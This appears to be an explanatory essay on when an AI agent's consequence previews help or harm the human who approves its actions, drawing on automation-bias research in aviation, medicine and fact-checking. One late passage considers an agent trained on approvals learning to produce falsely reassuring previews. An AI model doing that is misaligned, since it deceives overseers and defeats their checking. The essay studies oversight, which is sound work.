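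All of the damage comes from reduced checking. If the overseer checked just as hard after a clean preview as without one, $m$ would equal $u$, the threshold would be zero, and any preview that revealed anything would help. If they almost stopped checking after a clean preview, so that $m$ fell to 0.05, the threshold would rise to about 0.61. The threshold also rises with the overseer's own skill. Someone who catches 75% of harms unaided, with the other numbers unchanged, needs a revealing rate above 0.73, so a preview that helps a newcomer can make an experienced colleague worse at catching harms.

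### A clean preview can be informative and still do damage

Suppose 95% of harmless actions get a clean preview, meaning one that shows no harm. At $q = 0.8$, 4 harmful and 931 harmless actions have clean previews, so the chance of harm after a clean preview is about 0.4%. At $q = 0.3$, 14 of the 945 actions with clean previews are harmful, or about 1.5%. Both are below the 2% chance of harm before the overseer reads the preview. Even at $q = 0.3$, an overseer who relaxes after a clean preview is responding to real evidence. But they relax too much, since their catch rate falls by two-thirds when the risk has fallen by only about a quarter.

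On average, extra information can't worsen the decisions of someone who weighs it correctly, but that requires knowing where it came from. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational decision maker who learns from a model's predictions, and finds that one mistaken starting belief can lead to worse outcomes than having no predictions. In the paper's example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has two months to live. Heavy treatment might extend the patient's life if the software learned from patients who received little treatment, but palliative care is the better choice if it learned from patients who received the heaviest treatment. A doctor who is wrong about the training data can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a sound forecast. An overseer could similarly misread an agent's good record if it dates from months when a careful colleague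 was vetting every deletion.

People do adjust their checking to how well an aid performs. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing another task. The more often the alarm's silences were correct, the less often people checked for themselves when it was silent. Each 10-point rise in the share of correct silences went with a fall of about 9 points in checking, though this estimate rests on only two of the studies. So $m$ probably isn't fixed, and a better preview may lower it. If the revealing rate rose from 0.5 to 0.55 but the overseer's growing trust cut $m$ from 0.2 to 0.05, about 9.1 harmful actions would pass instead of 8.5.

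This adjustment is unlikely to settle at the right level for an agent's overseer. In the illustrative case, clean previews are right 98.5% of the time at $q = 0.3$ and 99.6% at $q = 0.8$. Even with the worse agent, only about one or two in 100 clean previews would hide a harm, and the overseer might not learn of them for months.

Checking less may also be rational for the person doing the checking. With no preview, an overseer who checks every action finds one harm per 83 checks. After clean previews at $q = 0.3$, finding one takes about 112 checks, assuming checks catch these hidden harms as reliably as any others. An employee who thinks catching one harm is worth at most 100 checks would sensibly stop checking clean previews, and 14.3 harmful actions would pass instead of 8. If catching one is worth 500 checks to the company, it would want the checking to continue. *Delegation and Verification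 Under AI* (2026), a theoretical analysis, similarly concludes that AI help can improve the work of people who are good at verifying it and worsen the work of others, even when everyone chooses rationally how much to delegate.

### False alarms

The other 5% of harmless actions, 49 of them, get a preview that wrongly shows harm. At $q = 0.8$ the overseer sees 65 warnings, of which 16 are real. With the preview, the overseer stops 4 more harmful actions than without it, but also has to deal with 49 false warnings. Leaving aside the time saved on clean previews, that is worthwhile only if a harmful action is more than about 12 times as bad as having to deal with a false warning. The tradeoff gets worse as harmful actions get rarer. With 2 in 1,000 instead of 20, there would be about 125 false warnings for each additional harmful action stopped.

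False warnings can also lower $c$. If three in four warnings are false, the overseer may start clicking through all of them, including the real ones. If $c$ falls from 0.95 to 0.7, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the preview that reveals 80% of harms no longer helps. If $c$ falls below $u$, even a preview that reveals every harm is worse than no preview.

### When the agent and the overseer miss the same things

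The model so far treats all harmful actions as equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that 10 of the 20 are obvious, so that an unaided overseer catches 90% of them, and 10 are obscure, so that the overseer catches 30%. The average catch rate is still 0.6. Suppose also that a clean preview cuts the overseer's chance of catching either kind to a third of what it was, and that the revealing rate is 0.5.

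If the preview reveals all the obvious harms and none of the obscure ones, the overseer catches 10.5 of the 20, fewer than the 12 they would catch alone. If it has the same revealing rate but reveals the obscure harms and none of the obvious ones, they catch 12.5. The nine spreadsheets on the shared drive are an example of the unfavourable case, because files that nobody has edited for two years look abandoned to both the employee and the agent.

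Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse a related problem mathematically. In their model, a person and an AI system each draw clues from a common pool, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's advice as independent of their own information and so counts the shared clues twice. If $\lambda$ is below one half, any AI improves the person's estimates. Above one half, the AI helps only if

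$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

where $\tau_A$ and $\tau_H$ are the precision of the AI's and the person's information (one divided by its variance) and $\tau_0$ is the precision of what anyone would assume beforehand. If $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1 and 60% of the AI's clues are shared, the AI needs a precision of at least 0.4 to be worth consulting.

Double counting does little harm in that example. An AI with a precision of 0.2 would increase the person's expected squared error by less than 1%. The harm is much larger in the catch-rate model because the overseer stops looking for clues, while the person in Amin and colleagues' model still has all of their clues. In both models, previews help more when they concentrate on what the overseer is likely to miss, and Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems with that aim.

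*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on tests involving deceptive behaviour, people often caught malicious intent that the AI had missed. An overseer who stopped checking whenever a forecast showed no problems would lose that advantage.

### The 70% figure

The best-known estimate of how reliable an automated aid must be to avoid doing harm comes from a 2007 synthesis by the human factors researchers Wickens and Dixon. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people doing a task with an imperfect aid and people doing it without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, and in which direction, then fitted a line relating that score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability,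 with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of its significance. They estimated the crossover at 65%, close to the original, but with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a crossover. The 70% figure is therefore much less secure than readers might assume from how often it is cited.

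Reliability in both analyses means the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, including the times it rightly stays silent, so the 70% figure isn't a revealing rate either. In the illustrative model, the preview with $q = 0.3$ is right about 937 of 1,000 actions, far above 70%, yet it makes the overseer worse. An agent that printed "no active project affected" on every request would be 98% reliable without revealing anything.

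The nearest equivalent to the revealing rate in these studies is the hit rate, the share of real problems that the aid flags. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the hit rate and how much people benefited. In one artificial detection task, an aid flagged only 40% of the signals, and people still did about half a standard deviation better with it than without. Detection was their only task, so they may have kept searching on their own, which would keep $m$ close to $u$. All nine comparisons in which the aid did harm involved people who monitored for problems while doing other work, such as flying a simulated aircraft. An overseer who handles approvals between other tasks is probably closer to that situation.

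The evidence on false alarms is also mixed. One of the two studies that found harm tested an aid that flagged every real problem but also gave a false alarm 80% of the time when nothing was wrong. People did more than two standard deviations worse with it than with no aid. Another aid in that study missed four problems in five but never gave a false alarm, and it produced one clearly negative result and one mildly positive one. But Schuler describes experiments with student pilots in which an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss worked better than one that made both errors equally often. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), which reports those experiments, also warns that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

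Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the data the aid used and knew that it made mistakes. The shared drive case differs because the agent has read folders that the employee hasn't. The employee can therefore learn more from the preview, but will also find it harder to spot a bad one.

### The model applied to fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that provides real data roughly relevant to this question. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate. Some worked alone, and others saw output from an AI fact-checker. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It gave the right verdict on 60.5% of them.

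| What raters saw | Raters correct when the AI was right | Raters correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |
| Search results and evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The 45% is calculated from the published averages. Raters working alone did about 10 points worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, so people and the AI tended to find the same sentences hard.

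Showing raters the AI's verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Showing the verdict therefore helps on average only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. (The match with the illustrative threshold is a coincidence.) The AI was right 60.5% of the time, only just above that, and raters' average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 69.8%, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Raters shown only the evidence did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. In this case $m$ is at least as high as $u$, so the AI needs no minimum accuracy for the aid to help.

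When the same pool of raters took part again later, with more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than no help. The catch-rate model predicts this, since the threshold rises with $u$. However, the raters were judging finished sentences that they could look up, which an overseer can't do with a forecast of what will happen to a project next quarter.

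### Following an aid and deciding well

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) argue for separating reliance from decision quality, though researchers often use the first to measure the second. In their terms, reliance is the behaviour of following or overriding advice, and decision quality depends on how many of the final decisions are correct. For example, an aid might be right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person might follow it on seven. If they override its three mistakes, all ten decisions are correct. If they follow all three mistakes and override three pieces of good advice, only four are correct, even though they relied on the aid just as much.

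Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in the person's judgment. An earlier paper by the same group, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, shows that people using this aid can reach a final accuracy of 70% while following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad and follows 70% of it at random will be right 58% of the time on average. If a redesigned screen persuades them to follow all of it, their accuracy rises to 70%, although they are no better at spotting mistakes and no longer catch any.

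An overseer's accuracy can be even more misleading. An overseer who approved all 1,000 of the agent's actions would be right 98% of the time and would let through all 20 harms. A company needs to know how often its overseers block harmful actions, measured separately for those whose preview showed the harm and those whose preview didn't. It would have to audit previews to find the second group, because nothing on the screen marks them.

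*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test that partly makes this separation. Default judgments are court rulings made when a defendant fails to respond, and the reviewers checked whether cases met a list of requirements. The researchers counted over-reliance only when an assisted reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. Some reviewers did this, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes, and on most requirements reviewers with the AI did better than either reviewers or the AI alone. Unassisted reviewers scored below the AI on every requirement, so $u$ was low relative to the aid, and the model would predict a benefit.

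Even this count can't show whether reviewers checked a recommendation before accepting it. Schuler's analysis distinguishes following an alarm unchecked from verifying it first, and adds a third category, agreement, for studies that didn't make clear whether people had checked. A log of approval clicks would likewise look the same whether the overseer opened the list of 412 files or read only one line.

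## What happens when an operator's predictor display is wrong?

Researchers can observe people checking a forecast more easily in a cockpit than on an approval screen. A pilot who doubts a forecast of another aircraft's path will look at that aircraft again or steer differently, and researchers can record both. Pilots have also worked with machine forecasts for longer than the overseers of AI agents have. They use a predictor display, a consequence preview that draws a line on a screen to show an operator where a vehicle or an industrial plant is heading over the next seconds or minutes.

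Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, credits the idea of the predictive display to Ziebolz and Paynter in 1953 and much of its development since 1960 to Kelley. The display spares the operator from working out mentally how a complicated machine will respond.

### How the computer draws the line

The computer models the vehicle's dynamics with equations for how the vehicle responds to its controls. It starts the model from the vehicle's current position and speed, with an assumption about how the operator will use the controls. It then runs the model faster than real time, so it simulates the next minute of travel in much less than a minute. Finally, it draws the predicted path and starts again from new readings.

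The computer can measure the vehicle's present state, but it has to guess the future use of the controls. The simplest guess is that the operator will leave them where they are. Take a ship moving at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) and turning at half a degree per second. If the helm stays put, the ship follows a circle, and after $T$ seconds it will have moved

$$\frac{v}{\omega}\sin \omega T \ \text{ forwards and } \ \frac{v}{\omega}(1-\cos \omega T) \ \text{ sideways}$$

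where $v$ is the speed and $\omega$ is the rate of turn in radians per second. Three minutes ahead, both distances come to 573 metres, and the display can mark that point exactly. But suppose the helmsman straightens up after one minute and the ship stops turning at once. It ends up 806 metres forwards and 377 metres sideways, about 300 metres from the mark. The readings were exact and the model of the ship was perfect, yet the path was wrong, and nothing about the line would have looked uncertain. The line about 412 files on the shared drive depends on a similar guess, that nobody will start using one of them before the deletion runs.

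Designers can build in other guesses about what the operator will do. For a simulated submarine, Kelley got better results by assuming that the operator would return the controls to neutral after a short delay. Another design, which Warner calls exploratory prediction, lets the operator try a control setting on the model alone and apply it to the vehicle only if the predicted path looks right. With the simplest display, an operator can explore only by moving the real controls and watching the predicted path, which may waste fuel or shake the passengers. In McCoy and Frost's rendezvous task, operators used 16% to 30% less fuel when the display didn't assume fixed controls.

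Warner ran an experiment in which people had to bring a simulated object to a target as quickly as possible. With exploratory prediction, their timing was about equally accurate however the task was set up. The simplest predictor did nearly as well. Without a predictor, results varied more and generally got worse the further ahead people had to predict for themselves. Warner gives the example of a ball, which people often throw hard at a target because a shorter flight gives errors in their own prediction less time to grow.

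### How far ahead to look

The prediction span is how far ahead the display predicts. If it is too short, operators have to extend the predicted line in their heads, and if it is too long, the far end distracts them. Warner adds that a long span can mislead when the operator will have to keep adjusting the controls, because the line is drawn as if they won't. A one-minute span would have been right for the turning ship. When Kelley let people choose the span in the submarine task, they chose shorter spans at higher speeds.

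A wrong guess costs more the further ahead the display looks. If an aircraft starts to turn while the display assumes it will fly straight, the error after $T$ seconds is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, \omega\, T^2$$

If an aircraft is flying at 325 knots and turning at 2 degrees per second, a straight predictor line is off by about 0.35 nautical miles at 15 seconds and about 3 miles at 45 seconds. Redrawing the line 15 seconds into the turn reduces the error at the 45-second mark to 1.4 miles, and redrawing it at 30 seconds reduces it to 0.35, but the pilot then has less time to get out of the way. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes the same tradeoff for collision alarms. An alarm that sounded just before impact could be right every time, but it would be too late for the pilot to act.

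A predictor display can help an operator even when its model is inaccurate. Warner cites an experiment by Bernotat in which people controlled a simulated system better with inaccurate predictions than with none. Kelley found the same, though with a poorer model the predictions were useful over a shorter span and people took longer to learn the task. Chestnut, Sollecito and Troutman found that in automatic landing systems, a model that responded faster than the aircraft caused overshoots, while a slower one made the whole system as sluggish as the model. Warner expected people to cope with such errors better than automatic controllers do, because people can learn how a display tends to be wrong.

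That tolerance depends on frequent updates. If fresh readings arrive rarely, or are themselves inaccurate, the model has to be better.

### Pilots with a predictor that was right

Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, tested predictors for "free flight", a proposal to make pilots, rather than air traffic controllers, responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Flight instructors flew a desktop simulator past one other aircraft and tried to keep that aircraft out of a protected zone reaching 3 miles around their own and 1,500 feet above and below. The number of pilots is eighteen in the summary but fifteen in the methods section, and the statistics fit fifteen.

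All three displays drew a line showing where the pilot's own aircraft was predicted to be over the next 45 seconds. The baseline display had no such line for the intruder, and the second display added one. The third also added a threat vector, which started from the pilot's predicted path and pointed towards where the intruder would pass closest. The vector was as long as the protected zone's radius, so if its tip touched the intruder's line, the two aircraft were on course for a conflict. Both symbols lit up when this happened.

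| Measure | Effect of adding the predictor and then the threat vector | Chance of a difference this large if the displays had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted conflicts | Fewer with each addition | Below 1% |
| Actual conflicts | Fewer with each addition | 9% |
| Rated mental demand | Lower with each addition | Below 1% |
| Overall rated workload | Lower, mostly from the intruder's line | 8% |

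The pilots also had to spot faint flashes at the top of the screen, a task that stood in for looking out of the window. They caught about 70% of the flashes and took about 4.1 seconds to respond, whichever display they had. The extra lines therefore didn't noticeably distract them or free up their attention for other things. The pilots did fly longer routes with the threat vector than with the intruder's line alone.

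The clearest benefit, fewer predicted conflicts, is partly circular, because a predicted conflict is one that would happen if both aircraft held their course, and the same calculation produces the lines. The result shows that pilots can steer to clear a conflict from the display. In this experiment that also kept them clear of the intruder, because the intruder never changed its heading or speed and so the line was always right. The instructions told pilots that the intruder would not change course or speed, so they had no reason to doubt the line.

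Even a correct forecast can add work. Trujillo (1998), in *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, gave twelve airline pilots simulated flights in which something was slowly failing, such as the cabin pressure. One group got no warning before the usual alarm. A second saw a message that a reading was rising or falling abnormally, and a third saw how many minutes remained before the alarm. The messages were always accurate, but average workload ratings were 28 out of 100 without them, 43 with the direction and 40 with the countdown. Only the difference between no message and the direction message was reliable, and each group had only four pilots. Pilots have set procedures for an alarm but not for a reading heading towards one, so the messages may have given them a decision to make. The line on the traffic display, by contrast, replaced a calculation they would otherwise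 have done themselves.

A display can avoid a wrong guess about another aircraft's controls by getting that aircraft's plans. Barhydt and Hansman (1997), in *Experimental Studies of the Effect of Intent Information on Cockpit Traffic Displays*, designed traffic displays with four levels of such information, from the other aircraft's position up to the route programmed into its flight computer. Their baseline was the collision-warning display already in use, which showed the other aircraft's position, altitude and rate of climb or descent. A display that has the route can draw a planned turn before it begins, though the other pilot may still depart from the plan.

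Goillau, in *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (1978), called the evidence for predictor displays "overwhelmingly favourable", but noted that it came largely from simulations and that few real workplaces used the displays. A simulation makes a predictor look better than it would in real use when the same programmers write both the simulated vehicle and the model that predicts it, because they can make the model as accurate as they like.

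### When the intruder's line was false

In later experiments on traffic displays, researchers made the predictor for the intruding aircraft wrong on some encounters. A 1999 conference paper reported that pilots' manoeuvres followed the predictor, and that a display feature highlighting its inaccuracy did little to change how much they relied on it. In 2000, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew reached the more reassuring conclusion that pilots who knew the error rate divided their attention fairly well.

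A pilot can look in the right places for sensible lengths of time and still steer by the predictor line, because the line shows where the intruder will be and the intruder's symbol shows only where it is now. If the line is wrong one time in ten, a pilot who knows this should still expect it to be right in any particular encounter. The pilot has a reason to steer differently only if something about this intruder suggests the line is wrong, such as a heading that has begun to change.

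The finding about manoeuvres deserves more weight for an overseer, because clicking "approve" deletes the files, however carefully the employee divided their attention beforehand. The reassuring finding also depends on pilots knowing the error rate, and a company that sees outcomes only for the actions it approved will struggle to give its overseers an equivalent figure.

### Alerts that are sometimes wrong

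A conflict alert reduces the forecast to a warning or no warning. Some of its errors are unavoidable because, as Colcombe explains, wind shifts, turbulence and deliberate changes of course can make a correctly calculated forecast wrong.

Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007), in *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, asked 24 pilots to estimate how close an intruding aircraft would come and when. An alert gave them the right category of distance on 83% of trials. About half the pilots used it, mostly on the harder trials. They did better than unaided pilots when the alert was right and no worse when it was wrong, apparently because it led them to look more closely at the aircraft themselves. An overseer would hope for this result, but the alerts also led pilots to underestimate how much time they had left. The pilots also had no other tasks competing for their attention.

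In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching the traffic. The alerts that warned them of conflicts were right about 75% of the time. Pilots whose alerts erred mostly towards false alarms scored 3.38 on a measure of how well they told conflicts from harmless traffic, against 1.89 for those whose alerts gave false alarms and missed conflicts equally often. The alerts themselves scored no higher than about 1.6, so both groups must have corrected many of the alerts' errors by looking at the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses to alerts gave pilots more time to see how an encounter developed, but they could not fully explain the size of the gap. Adding a third kind of alert, meaning "maybe", brought no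 general benefit.

The advantage of frequent false alarms may not hold outside the laboratory. About half the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, and 70% of alarms were correct. If only one aircraft in 100 were a conflict, about 2% of the same system's alarms would be correct. The effect on the joystick steering task is also uncertain. Pilots steered more accurately with the alerts that gave more false alarms, but Colcombe concluded in a dissertation using a similar set-up that more false alarms made steering worse.

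The harm is easier to see in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), which tracked the eyes of student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. An alarm reported failures that had already begun rather than forecasting them, but, as with a predictor display, the pilots had to choose between trusting the aid and checking for themselves. They knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which way it tended to err.

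| Alarm | Failures caught at busy moments | Delay before looking at the gauges | Share of viewing time on the gauges at quiet moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 s | 13% |
| Always right | 100% | 4.5 s | 5.7% |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 s | 11.3% |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% | 4 s | 18.6% |

At quiet moments every group caught every failure, and the groups with an alarm responded sooner. At busy moments, pilots with either type of unreliable alarm did much worse than pilots with none. Those who got many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then typically spent several more seconds checking before they responded. Those whose alarm often missed failures watched the gauges more than unaided pilots did, but still caught fewer failures. Each pilot met only ten failures, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results show that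 distrusting an aid doesn't guarantee good checking. These pilots knew their alarm was unreliable and adjusted where they looked, but not enough to make up for it when they were busy.

A higher reliability figure would not by itself predict better results. A review by Wickens and Xu (2002), *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, found only a weak link between how reliable an aid is and how much people gain when it works or lose when it fails. The review also separates the first failure from later ones. According to Colcombe, the first can be especially harmful because an operator who has never known the aid to miss anything may have stopped looking. An agent's spotless record of cleanups could likewise lead its overseer to stop looking just before the agent encounters the nine spreadsheets.

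### From the traffic display to the approval screen

An overseer could borrow a test from exploratory prediction. Before approving the cleanup, the employee could ask the agent to preview a different cleanup that includes a folder the finance team plainly uses. If the answer is still "no active project affected", the preview evidently doesn't depend on the facts. A changed answer proves less, since the agent may have information about that folder but none about the quarterly script.

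Overseers will probably share the pilots' tendency to act on a forecast, but the employee lacks a safeguard that the pilots had. The pilots could see the real intruder on the screen beside its predicted path, so they could notice a false prediction within seconds as the two diverged. The agent's line about 412 files stays the same even if it is wrong. Xu's pilots avoided harm by paying closer attention to the traffic, but an employee who studies the list more closely will find only the same dates. The pilot studies may therefore give too favorable a picture of previews of effects that the overseer can't observe.

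Wind can push an aircraft off its predicted path whether or not the change suits the pilot, and nobody trained the predictor display to get its predictions accepted. But if developers train an agent on approvals, it may make more of the errors that win approval, such as previews that are falsely reassuring. Suppose an agent produces 100 previews, 50 reassuring and 50 warning of harm, and 10 of the 100 are wrong. If the errors are split evenly, 5 of the 50 reassuring previews miss a problem. If all the errors are in the reassuring previews, 10 of the 50 miss a problem. An overseer who knew only the overall error rate would then expect 10% of reassuring previews to be wrong, when 20% were.

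## Do people notice when automated advice is wrong?

The employee who approves a bad cleanup of the shared drive sees nothing on the screen that contradicts the preview. But people also follow wrong advice when accurate instruments beside it show that it is wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a fallible computer monitor with people who had only their instruments.

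### Six silences and six false instructions

Eighty students flew a simple simulation, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and displayed which button to press. The experimenters warned this half that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told everyone that the gauges and the map were always right.

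Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results. Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (2.44 of the six on average), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (3.92 of six on average), although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

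The students underestimated the monitor, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more bad instructions followed fewer of them, and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility followed more. But a generally low opinion of the monitor wasn't enough to make people check it.

Over all 100 events, students who had the monitor gave more correct responses than students without it (88.7 against 83.7). Skitka and colleagues report in the abstract of the published paper that people without the monitor did better, but that is true only of the events the monitor missed. Students with the monitor gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. The average loss per failure was therefore about four times the average gain per correct prompt, so a monitor with the same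 effects would have to be right about 80% of the time to break even. This counts every event equally, but on the shared drive one bad deletion might outweigh hundreds of smooth approvals, so the agent's previews would have to be right far more often.

### Not looking, or looking and following anyway

Pilots have more reason to be careful than students earning course credit, but they made a similar error in a simulator. Aviation Today's account of the research describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco during which a false engine-fire message appeared. The pilots had heard beforehand about five other signs of fire that they could check, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

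So the pilots knew the rule and didn't apply it. They may not have checked the other signs, or they may have checked them and followed the message anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of such errors, distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and still follow the machine. An approval screen that shows the overseer the evidence could help with the weak form but would do little for the strong one.

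Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and attributed both missed problems and wrongly followed advice largely to a lack of attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine is handling. They may miss a gauge entering its red zone, or follow an instruction to press a button without first checking it against the gauge. They may also look straight at a reading that contradicts the instruction and not take it in. The review found that people monitor automation too little when manual tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

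This account fits the drone pilots with unreliable alarms, who caught every failure at quiet moments and missed many at busy ones. It also fits an eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that an aid's failure to mark something can affect where people look.

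One of Skitka's results fits less well with the idea that the monitor let students shift their attention to the joystick. If it had, students with the monitor should have tracked the target better than students without it, but they didn't do so reliably. They also found the session just as difficult as the other students did. Some of the attention they withdrew from the gauges may have gone unused, as happens when people in a group leave the effort to others. The article in Aviation Today makes the same comparison.

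Telling people to check the instructions also had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction, and one group heard in training that they must verify each one. Neither reminder reliably reduced errors, nor did working in pairs. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6 of six, against 3.8 with ordinary training), but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. It is easier to remember to check an instruction that has just appeared than to notice that one is missing.

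### A suggested plan changes what people compare

People who study the evidence closely can still end up with a bad plan. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with a computer's help. Ten pilots had to sketch each route themselves, one leg at a time, while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The computer suggested a route to the last ten as soon as it detected a problem. All 30 had the same weather maps and could sketch their own routes.

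The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. Of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion, four chose the route, as did three of the ten who could request routes and one of the ten who only sketched. With groups this small, a gap as large as four against one would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The researchers also recorded the pilots' remarks as they planned, which are better evidence of the suggestion's effect.

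Nine of the ten pilots who got the bad suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers. But several rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence in its last third, and fell back on the computer's route without considering that the storms beside it might move. One of them later told the researchers that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

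An easier flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, shows more clearly how the computer's suggestion influenced pilots. Every pilot went north of a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it proposed, which turned back towards the storms early. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, two chose that one and six stayed further out. To draw the next leg, these pilots had to zoom in on the point where the route turned, where they could see how close it came to the storms. Several wondered aloud what would happen if the weather shifted. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for the difference. They admit that they hadn't foreseen this difference, because they too had overlooked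 the uncertainty in the forecast.

Sketching also led to some inefficient routes. On another flight, four of the ten sketchers took a southern route into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern route. Three of those four had never looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way round the storms and used 24% more fuel than on the western route.

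An employee who receives a list of 412 files on the shared drive, chosen for deletion by date, will probably ask whether the list is right but may never ask whether date is a sensible way to choose. Someone who had to pick the folders one by one would come to the finance folder and might wonder who uses it, but they would need most of a day and might delete something the agent would have kept.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

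Medical advice is harder to check than whether a gauge is in its red zone, and in that respect it is closer to a forecast. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez describes, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale, BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

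| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, though the most experienced readers still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

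The 12 errors in 40 are far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate could have made each error either more or less likely to mislead readers. It gave them more chances than usual to become suspicious, so rarer errors might be even more likely to mislead them.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

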